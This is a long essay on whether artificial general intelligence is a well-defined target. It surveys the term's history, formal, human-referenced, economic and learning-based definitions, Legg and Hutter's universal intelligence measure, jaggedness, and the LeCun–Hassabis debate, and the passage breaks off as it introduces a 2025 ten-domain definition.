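# Is artificial general intelligence a well-defined target, and can anyone be an expert in it before it exists?

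## What does "AGI" mean, and what would make it a well-defined target?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence, which most people who use the term compare with human competence. A chess program only plays chess, while an AGI would also draft a contract, learn Portuguese, and pick up tasks its makers had never thought of. Companies raise money to build AGI, governments write policy in anticipation of it, and researchers forecast the year it will arrive.

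People do not agree on what AGI is. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was close with the release of its model Astra. The science writer George Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. This disagreement raises the questions of whether AGI is defined well enough to aim at, measure or predict, and whether anyone can be an expert on it when people cannot settle whether it exists yet.

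### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, which warned that molecular manufacturing and machine intelligence could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read more like a description of a mind than the original does.

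Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the term now in use came from a search for a book title. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". In an interview with the research institute MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled finding this title too edgy, since specialised AI is real too. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. The book came out in 2007.

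"Strong AI" was also available, but Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives two reasons against it. Philosophers already used the term for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion. The editors used "narrow AI" as the opposite of AGI. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that nearly the whole field was building programs for single areas such as chess or medical diagnosis. Some programs could verify theorems in one sort of logic, but none was good at mathematical reasoning in general.

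Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, objected to the contrast. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, she described the term as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing the real work and those wasting their time. But several of the "narrow" projects later contributed to more general systems.

So people first used the term as a shared label, to show what they were *not* doing. Goertzel wanted the new community to stay neutral about methods, and about forty researchers came to its first workshop in 2006 without agreeing on a definition, according to Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated). A label without an agreed definition works well for starting a field but much less well for specifying a target, and the specifications people have proposed since then set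 different targets.

### Four families of definition

Formal definitions describe intelligence mathematically, without reference to humans. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote a formula to measure it.

Human-referenced definitions compare AI with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal from 33 researchers, requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

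Economic definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gubrud's examples of mines and battles also fit this category.

Learning-based definitions base intelligence on how well a system acquires new skills, not on what it can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet defends the best-known version, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. He argues that enough training data can produce skill at almost any task, so a high score on a familiar task is little evidence of intelligence.

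These definitions differ widely. A bright six-year-old fails OpenAI's outright, falls well short of the one based on an educated adult, and does rather well by Chollet's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compared three of the most cited recent proposals and concluded that they describe three separate quantities rather than different ways of estimating one.

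### Four things "well-defined" can mean

People who call AGI ill-defined may have different complaints in mind, and a term can be well defined in one respect but poorly defined in another.

"AGI" has several separate meanings, just as "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that looks after money. Writers often distinguish this kind of ambiguity from vagueness, where a single meaning has a fuzzy edge, though *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for both. Context nearly always makes clear which meaning of "bank" is intended, but it doesn't for "AGI", because people use the rival meanings in the same conversations about the same machines, and sometimes in the same company. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. A system could be smarter than most people and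 still be unable to hold down a job.

People also confuse how *broad* a system is with how *good* it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could barely construct an argument but would attempt nearly any task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language models, and that many people who say "AGI" now mean something superhuman. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls the result an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word.

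Aguilera Briones doubts that speakers will clear up the ambiguity simply by saying which meaning they intend. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that are used to judge as well as describe, so that competent speakers keep disagreeing about them whatever the evidence. "Intelligence" has several features of such a concept, though perhaps not all. Because money and regulation depend on the label, it would be surprising if everyone gave it up.

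A word can also have a single meaning but no exact boundary. People understand "bald" without being able to say how many hairs a man must lose. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd makes this point about *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind that grades systems by how many tasks they can do and how well. Both scales are continuous, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Todd would still draw the line at the human level, arguing that a machine beyond it stops being a tool for workers and starts to resemble an addition to the workforce. That is a reason to care about systems near the human level, but it doesn't provide an exact cut-off. Humans differ enormously from one another, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that there is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities, and no fixed allowance of time and tools.

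The vague boundary of "AGI" often matters little, because there are clear cases on both sides of it, as there are with "bald". It matters when something depends on the exact moment AGI arrives, as a forecast of the year does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year in which AGI came.

A well-defined target also needs a way to check whether it has been met. A metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and any competent laboratory can compare a rod with that and get the same answer. Philosophers of science call a definition operational if it specifies which observations would settle whether the term applies. Definitions of AGI rarely do this. *Levels of AGI*, as Scientific American noted, does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish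 the human skill levels for comparison. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether "most" work means most hours, most wages or most occupations. It also does not specify which year's work to count, which matters because work that machines do cheaply tends to fall in price and may no longer count as "economically valuable".

A definition of AGI can be exact or testable without being useful. Legg and Hutter's formula is exact, but nobody can compute its value. Defining AGI as whatever scores 90% on a certain exam would be unambiguous and easy to test, but quite possibly worthless.

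The term "AGI" might not pick out a real property. Anyone can recognise a fish, but the word "fish" groups animals by their shape and where they live, and a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout. "Mammal" picks out a single branch of descent, so someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can expect its species to have hair and produce milk. "AGI" would be like "mammal" if general competence had a common underlying basis, so that success on one set of tasks allowed reasonable predictions about the rest.

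Psychology has a candidate for that root. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*. The complexity scientist David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores. He distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical summary of the correlations between tests, from *psychological g*, a cause in the mind that produces those correlations, and notes that people confuse the two. The summary can be sound even if no such cause exists, for instance if each test draws on a few of many small abilities and different tests share some of them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, and that abilities can even work against each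 other, as in young children, who are flexible, fast learners but poor long-term planners.

Krakauer then treated language models as if they were the people taking the tests, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare systems. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five of the benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. That looks like a stronger *g* than the human one, but newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which alone would produce such a pattern. Almost any two skills will similarly correlate in a group of children aged four to fourteen, because older children tend to be better at both. The models also learned from overlapping text, and their developers tune them to known benchmarks. Krakauer also split the models by period and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The single factor explained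 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began training systems to reason at length before answering. Four models are very few, and Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor, but the drop is what one would expect if the models' abilities had begun to vary more independently.

### Jaggedness

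This unevenness is called jaggedness. AI systems exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the metaphor to a 2023 field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test in which researchers added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Every model they tried in 2025 did substantially worse.

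*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks. For each task, it subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how far people's scores spread. The spread of these results across tasks is the model's jaggedness index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human comparison group averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. It scored 1.02 standard deviations below the average on a set of visual puzzles, giving it an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on these tasks, and the index fell to 0.91.

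Two tasks can illustrate the method but can't show a trend. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that people should expect AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven. The index is also slanted toward humans, because a machine with exactly the same uneven strengths and weaknesses as people would count as perfectly smooth.

Jaggedness determines whether the choice of definition matters. "Adult" can mean physically mature, old enough to vote, or able to earn a living, but this ambiguity rarely causes trouble because a person usually meets all three definitions within a few years. If machine abilities had risen together, systems would have met the economic, human-referenced and learning-based definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the choice among them would have made little practical difference. When abilities rise separately,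 years can pass between meeting one definition and meeting the next.

The common meaning of AGI has narrowed because machines could not do physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, speaking to Scientific American, common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

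### Why the definition decides who the experts are

Who counts as an expert on AGI depends on how the term is defined. Everyone agrees on what a heart is, so it is clear what cardiologists are experts in, but AGI has several definitions that call for different kinds of knowledge. If AGI is defined by economically valuable work, labour economists and people who run firms ought to know a good deal about it. If it is defined as matching an educated adult's mental abilities, the relevant knowledge belongs partly to psychologists who design tests. If the definition is formal, the authority might be a mathematician who has never trained a model. Engineers at the leading laboratories know about the systems they build, but whether they therefore know about AGI depends on whether those systems are AGI, or are on the way to it, under the chosen definition.

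Wang concludes that, with no consensus on how to measure AGI, claims that it has arrived, or will arrive in a given year, "are only personal opinions". That seems too strong. Once a speaker defines AGI in a way that observation can test, some people will have better grounds for the claim than others. But the speaker has to give the definition first. A forecaster who says 2027 and another who says 2045 may expect exactly the same machines in the same years, and disagree only about which of them to call AGI.

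## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

One could try to define AGI without reference to humans. Most researchers accept humans as an example of general intelligence, but a definition based on one species will include traits peculiar to that species. Designers of IQ tests, for example, pick abilities that matter to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to use the theory of computation to build a measure that would work equally well for a person, a chess program and a machine nobody has imagined yet.

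### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter started from their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part mathematically.

An *agent*, written π, is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment*, written μ, is whatever it acts on. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far, and μ does the same for each possible next observation and reward. These definitions don't depend on how the agent or environment works inside, so a person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent.

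In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses the number of heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to keep guessing one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but a designer can turn the same set-up into chess, a maze or an exam by changing what earns the reward.

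Adding up an agent's rewards requires deciding how much weight to give early and late rewards. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second pulls ahead after round 640. The standard fix is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the ranking of agents depends on the rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the balance between early and late rewards is part of each environment. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ.

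The "wide range of environments" is the set E of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test.

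For simplicity they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high one, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will do. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes environment μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight, which makes the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of agent π, written Υ (upsilon), is then

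Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in E.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It gets nearly all the reward available at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. A crude learner that only records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. The measure was not designed to favour humans. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, and thought they might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing signals from human sense organs.

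AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described earlier, achieves the highest possible score. Before each move, it considers every computable environment, gives more credence to simple ones that fit what it has seen, works through the possible futures in each, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The formula therefore also defines perfect intelligence as AIXI's behaviour.

### Nobody can compute the score

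To find K(μ), one has to know that no shorter program would produce the same output. Some shorter programs will run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually stop with the right output or run forever. So nobody can calculate the weights, let alone the infinite sum.

Legg and Hutter admit this, and argue that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests instead. If passing those tests were the definition, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random.

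One proposed way to estimate Υ, the universal intelligence measure, is to generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and weight the agent's scores by the length of the programs. Legg and Veness (2011) warned in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test would not be straightforward because the measure is "only asymptotically computable". More computation brings the estimate closer to the true value, but there is no general way to know how close it is.

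### The ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a language for statisticians may take forty in another. Defining Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires somebody to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs all the programs.

Theorists can often ignore this choice, because any such machine can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes a complexity by at most the length of a translator. A 100-bit translator hardly matters when the program is a million bits long. But Υ gets most of its value from the shortest programs, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 100 bits could change that weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

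A difference of two bits in program length can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. Agent A scores 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, and agent B does the reverse. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the game is 1 bit long and the shortest for the maze is 3 bits, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8, so A ranks higher. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and B ranks higher.

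| Reference machine | Agent | Guessing game | Maze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 bit, maze 3 bits | A | 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.0125 | 0.4625 |
| Game 1 bit, maze 3 bits | B | 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1125 | 0.1625 |
| Game 3 bits, maze 1 bit | A | 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1125 | 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.1625 |
| Game 3 bits, maze 1 bit | B | 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.0125 | 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.4625 |

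The agents behave identically on both machines, but A is far more intelligent on one and B on the other.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect could be severe. They start with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but sends it to "hell", where reward is zero forever, once it does anything else. They then choose a reference machine on which the program for this environment is extremely short, so that an AIXI using that machine starts out nearly certain that it is in this environment. As long as AIXI expects even a little reward from doing nothing, it does nothing. It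 never discovers that other actions wouldn't lead to hell, because it would have to risk hell to find out.

The same trick works for other policies. In a game of predicting binary digits, it can make AIXI stick to a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, when random guessing would get half. In general, an AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when an evaluator measures it on another machine. An evaluator can also rig the measure so that a normal AIXI scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

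That is a little too strong. They proved that perverse machines exist, but not that two sensible machines would give different answers on whether a person is more intelligent than Deep Blue. Still, excluding the perverse machines requires a criterion for "sensible", and the obvious candidates fail. One is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but this can admit the machine that keeps AIXI following a fixed policy. With the threshold for "a little reward" at one in a thousand, that machine can imitate the standard one with just 10 extra bits, and if the policy is as simple as doing nothing, the translator in the other direction can be short too. Leike and Hutter also point out that this rule just moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines from how easily each one simulates the others,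 and found that the calculation has no stable answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. Without Occam's razor, the formula has no weights, and different weights produce different rankings. Legg and Hutter removed humans from the formula, but mathematics alone doesn't determine which environments matter, so someone still has to decide.

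### Learning with limited means

Universal intelligence measures how much an agent achieves. François Chollet's 2019 definition instead measures "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. It takes account of the system's priors, which are what it knows before it starts, whether from evolution or from its programmers. It also takes account of the system's experience, meaning the practice it gets, and of generalisation difficulty, which is roughly how far new situations differ from those it has practised on.

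Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, unless its programmers had built in a strategy for the game. He designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test for this kind of efficiency.

The idea of efficient learning does not refer to humans, but Chollet chooses to measure it across the range of human abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as granting that human intelligence is "general" only "in a limited sense", and as arguing that researchers "should benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence".

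In 1995, Pei Wang defined intelligence without reference to humans, as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, an intelligent system always has to act without knowing enough or having time to think everything through. AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment, but it has unlimited computation and considers everything before every move. It is therefore not intelligent at all by Wang's definition, even though it has the highest possible universal intelligence.

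Legg and Hutter quote this definition and call such resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, there is no need to say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had too much power. And no one would call a rat with human-level abilities *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

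The rat is a good argument against treating efficiency as the whole of intelligence. But Wang could reply with a theorem from Leike and Hutter. Suppose an agent looks up its actions in an enormous table of what AIXI would do in every possible situation during its first so many steps, then does anything it likes. If later rewards count for less and the table is big enough, this agent scores as close to AIXI as one wants. Legg and Hutter would accept the result, since they do not care what happens inside an agent, but most people would say that the intelligence belonged to whoever filled in the table. Wang's own definition has a different weakness, because it gives no scale. A bacterium also adapts without knowing enough, and the definition alone gives no way to measure how much less intelligent it is than a person.

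### What "no free lunch" does and does not show

People who doubt that general intelligence is possible often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, of which David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997. Suppose each of four boxes contains a black or a white marble. A learner opens three, finds white marbles in all of them, and has to guess the fourth. If every arrangement of marbles is equally likely, the fourth is as likely to be black as white, so guessing white because the others were white works no better than guessing black. The same holds whatever the first three boxes contain. If every possible world is given equal weight, every learning method does only as well as chance, on average, at predicting what it has not seen.

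A learner can therefore succeed only by favouring some worlds over others, but a system may still be able to learn a very wide range of things in this world. The theorems give every possible world equal weight, and nearly all of those worlds are patternless noise, because random sequences vastly outnumber those with a short description. People can learn both Portuguese and plumbing because their world has regularities, such as words keeping their meanings and water running downhill. Legg and Hutter's measure explicitly gives more weight to worlds with such regularities, so the theorems do not apply to it.

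Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that true generality is not feasible. They list Legg and Hutter's definition among the infeasible ones because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, is a matter of degree, so a system can have some of it without being good at everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, almost nothing is left for each. That would be decisive if every task needed its own share, but learning to read helps with history, law and cookery. They accept that related tasks can help one another, and point out that unrelated ones can interfere when they compete for the same capacity in a network. How much real tasks have in common has to be found by experiment, because a theorem about all possible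 tasks can't settle it.

### AGI as a relation

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) makes this dependence on a choice of worlds part of the definition. It treats AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, data, time and tools. "This system is an AGI" is then incomplete without the other terms, just as "Leeds is north" is incomplete without saying north of what.

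Once someone has filled in the blanks, the agent has to meet nine conditions. It must succeed at most tasks drawn from the distribution, learn new ones from limited practice, do better on tasks because of earlier ones, combine its skills, and cope with small changes to a task. It must also pursue goals, benefit from tools, accurately judge its chances of success, and stay within constraints. Most of these conditions allow some failures. A user of the definition might let the agent fail 5% of the time.

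Majumdar then proves several theorems, but they are weaker than the conclusions in the text. One is that the same agent can count as an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof compares two distributions of one task each, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly. This proves the theorem, but nobody would test for generality with a single task, so we learn little from it about whether two broad and reasonable distributions would give different results.

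Majumdar also writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from qualifying as an AGI. The proof of this theorem adds a task that the agent fails, but it works only if that task makes up more of the mix than the allowed failure rate. If the definition allows 5% failure, an agent that failed nothing in the original mix would still qualify after any change smaller than 5%. A similar argument about robustness to altered tasks works only if the definition allows no failures.

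*The Relativity of AGI* also concludes that there is no AGI independent of the distribution of tasks. It bases this on a theorem that an agent's lowest average score, across all possible distributions over a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. The theorem is true, but it implies that an agent that did well at every task on the list would pass under every distribution. Another theorem, about transfer, limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on the tasks it practised and its average on new tasks from the same distribution. The limit gets tighter the less the agent's final state depends on the particular practice tasks. When that dependence is weak, the theorem is a reason to trust the measured score, though Majumdar presents it as a reason for doubt.

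Majumdar infers from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can certify AGI for every possible agent, and that plans in which an AI verifies its own improved successors are therefore ill-posed. The theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can inspect the code of any other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has some non-trivial property. But it also rules out a perfect procedure for deciding whether a program will ever print "hello", and programmers can still find out what particular programs print. Rice's theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have a budget, so if the list of tasks is finite, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on all of them.

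The definition still holds, and it barely depends on the theorems. A claim that a system is generally intelligent is incomplete until the speaker specifies the tasks and resources. Majumdar calls it a category error to predict a date for AGI without this information. But many useful properties are relative. A watch, for example, is waterproof only down to a certain depth, which the manufacturer prints on the back.

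### Are humans general?

If generality always depends on a choice of tasks, perhaps people should stop using the word. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks they should. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in December 2025 that "general intelligence" is just a name for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search enough possible moves. They do not notice how narrow they are because they consider only the problems they can imagine. As LeCun says in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine".

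Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He conceded the "no free lunch" point that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

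Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors replied in February 2026 that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess compared with other people but not *objectively* good, because a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write.

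Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is the weakest part of his case. A home computer from 1985 could also run any program, given unlimited time and memory, and nobody thought it was intelligent. Running a supplied program is very different from finding the right one through experience. LeCun's standard, by contrast, is too strict. Nearly all of the possible functions that people cannot learn are noise, which nothing else can learn either, so no finite system could be general and the word would have no use. People are general compared with Deep Blue, just as a general hospital is general compared with an eye hospital even though it does not treat every disease in every species. Goldfeder and colleagues more or less accept this when they write that humans can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

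LeCun has a stronger case when he objects to treating humans as the *standard* of generality. Bats find their way by echo, which most people cannot do, and a system that learned only what people can learn would miss a great deal. This objection applies to Hassabis's own target. Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he defined AGI as a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He had earlier defended generality in terms of what is computable, but this definition depends on a comparison with people.

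The two men disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Both think that finite minds specialise and that people can learn a great many things. They disagree about how much to credit to a single brain. Carlsen loses to a chess program, but people wrote the program. If writing programs counts as part of what human intelligence can do, its range is far wider than LeCun allows. If it doesn't, inventing chess should not count for much either, since that took many people and probably several centuries.

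### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also of adapting to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent with its own use of the word "general", and possible to assess, and they argue that the popular definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these requirements. They would measure SAI by how fast it learns new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call it general and do not want humans as the benchmark. LeCun has also expressed the idea by paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills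 of the singularity"*, 2026).

Goldfeder and colleagues accompany their proposal with a prediction that specialised AI systems will outperform general ones. The AI that folds proteins, they write, should not be the one that folds laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. A counterexample came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, which people also use to write emails. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that this success still came from specialisation, since they say that some seemingly general models do best by sending each query to specialised parts of themselves. But if a general system counts as specialised whenever it does well, it is hard to see what result could count against the prediction.

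Speed of learning is also hard to measure, because it depends on what the learner already knows. When Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun objected that AI still could not drive fully autonomously, while most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one of the replies: "Technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training." Chollet's definition corrects for priors and experience for this reason, but the metric for SAI, as Goldfeder and colleagues state it, does not. Under that metric, a system that had already practised on a billion hours of driving would seem to learn very fast when it adapted to a new car.

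Somebody also has to choose which skills the system should learn. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks, but an evaluator of SAI would need a list too. They limit the non-human part of the list to tasks with "utility", to exclude infinitely many useless ones, but they don't define utility. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria. Either one would bring humans back into the definition, since both depend on what people will pay for or agree on.

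## Can human abilities serve as the measure?

Most definitions of AGI compare AI with people, which LeCun wants to avoid. But "human-level" is vague, and since 2023 several groups have tried to make it measurable. They have to choose which people and tasks to use for comparison, and decide how to judge a system that does some tasks very well and others very badly.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" are higher still. A system counts as general at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of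 September 2023 were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks, so they rated as Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues suggest that Competent AGI is closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

"Skilled" here means having the skill in question. A system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate English speakers, and one that reads X-rays would presumably be compared with radiologists. The standard therefore combines the abilities of many people, and no single person would qualify as Competent, because nobody can read X-rays like a radiologist, draft wills like a solicitor, and do as well in most other skilled work.

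The ladder has several grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five grades of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Aguilera Briones adds that the framework comes from a leading AI laboratory with an interest in how its own systems rate, and that it names no outside body to certify the ratings.

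### Ten domains from intelligence testing

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*. The paper uses a single well-educated adult as the standard and explicitly rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such adults collectively know.

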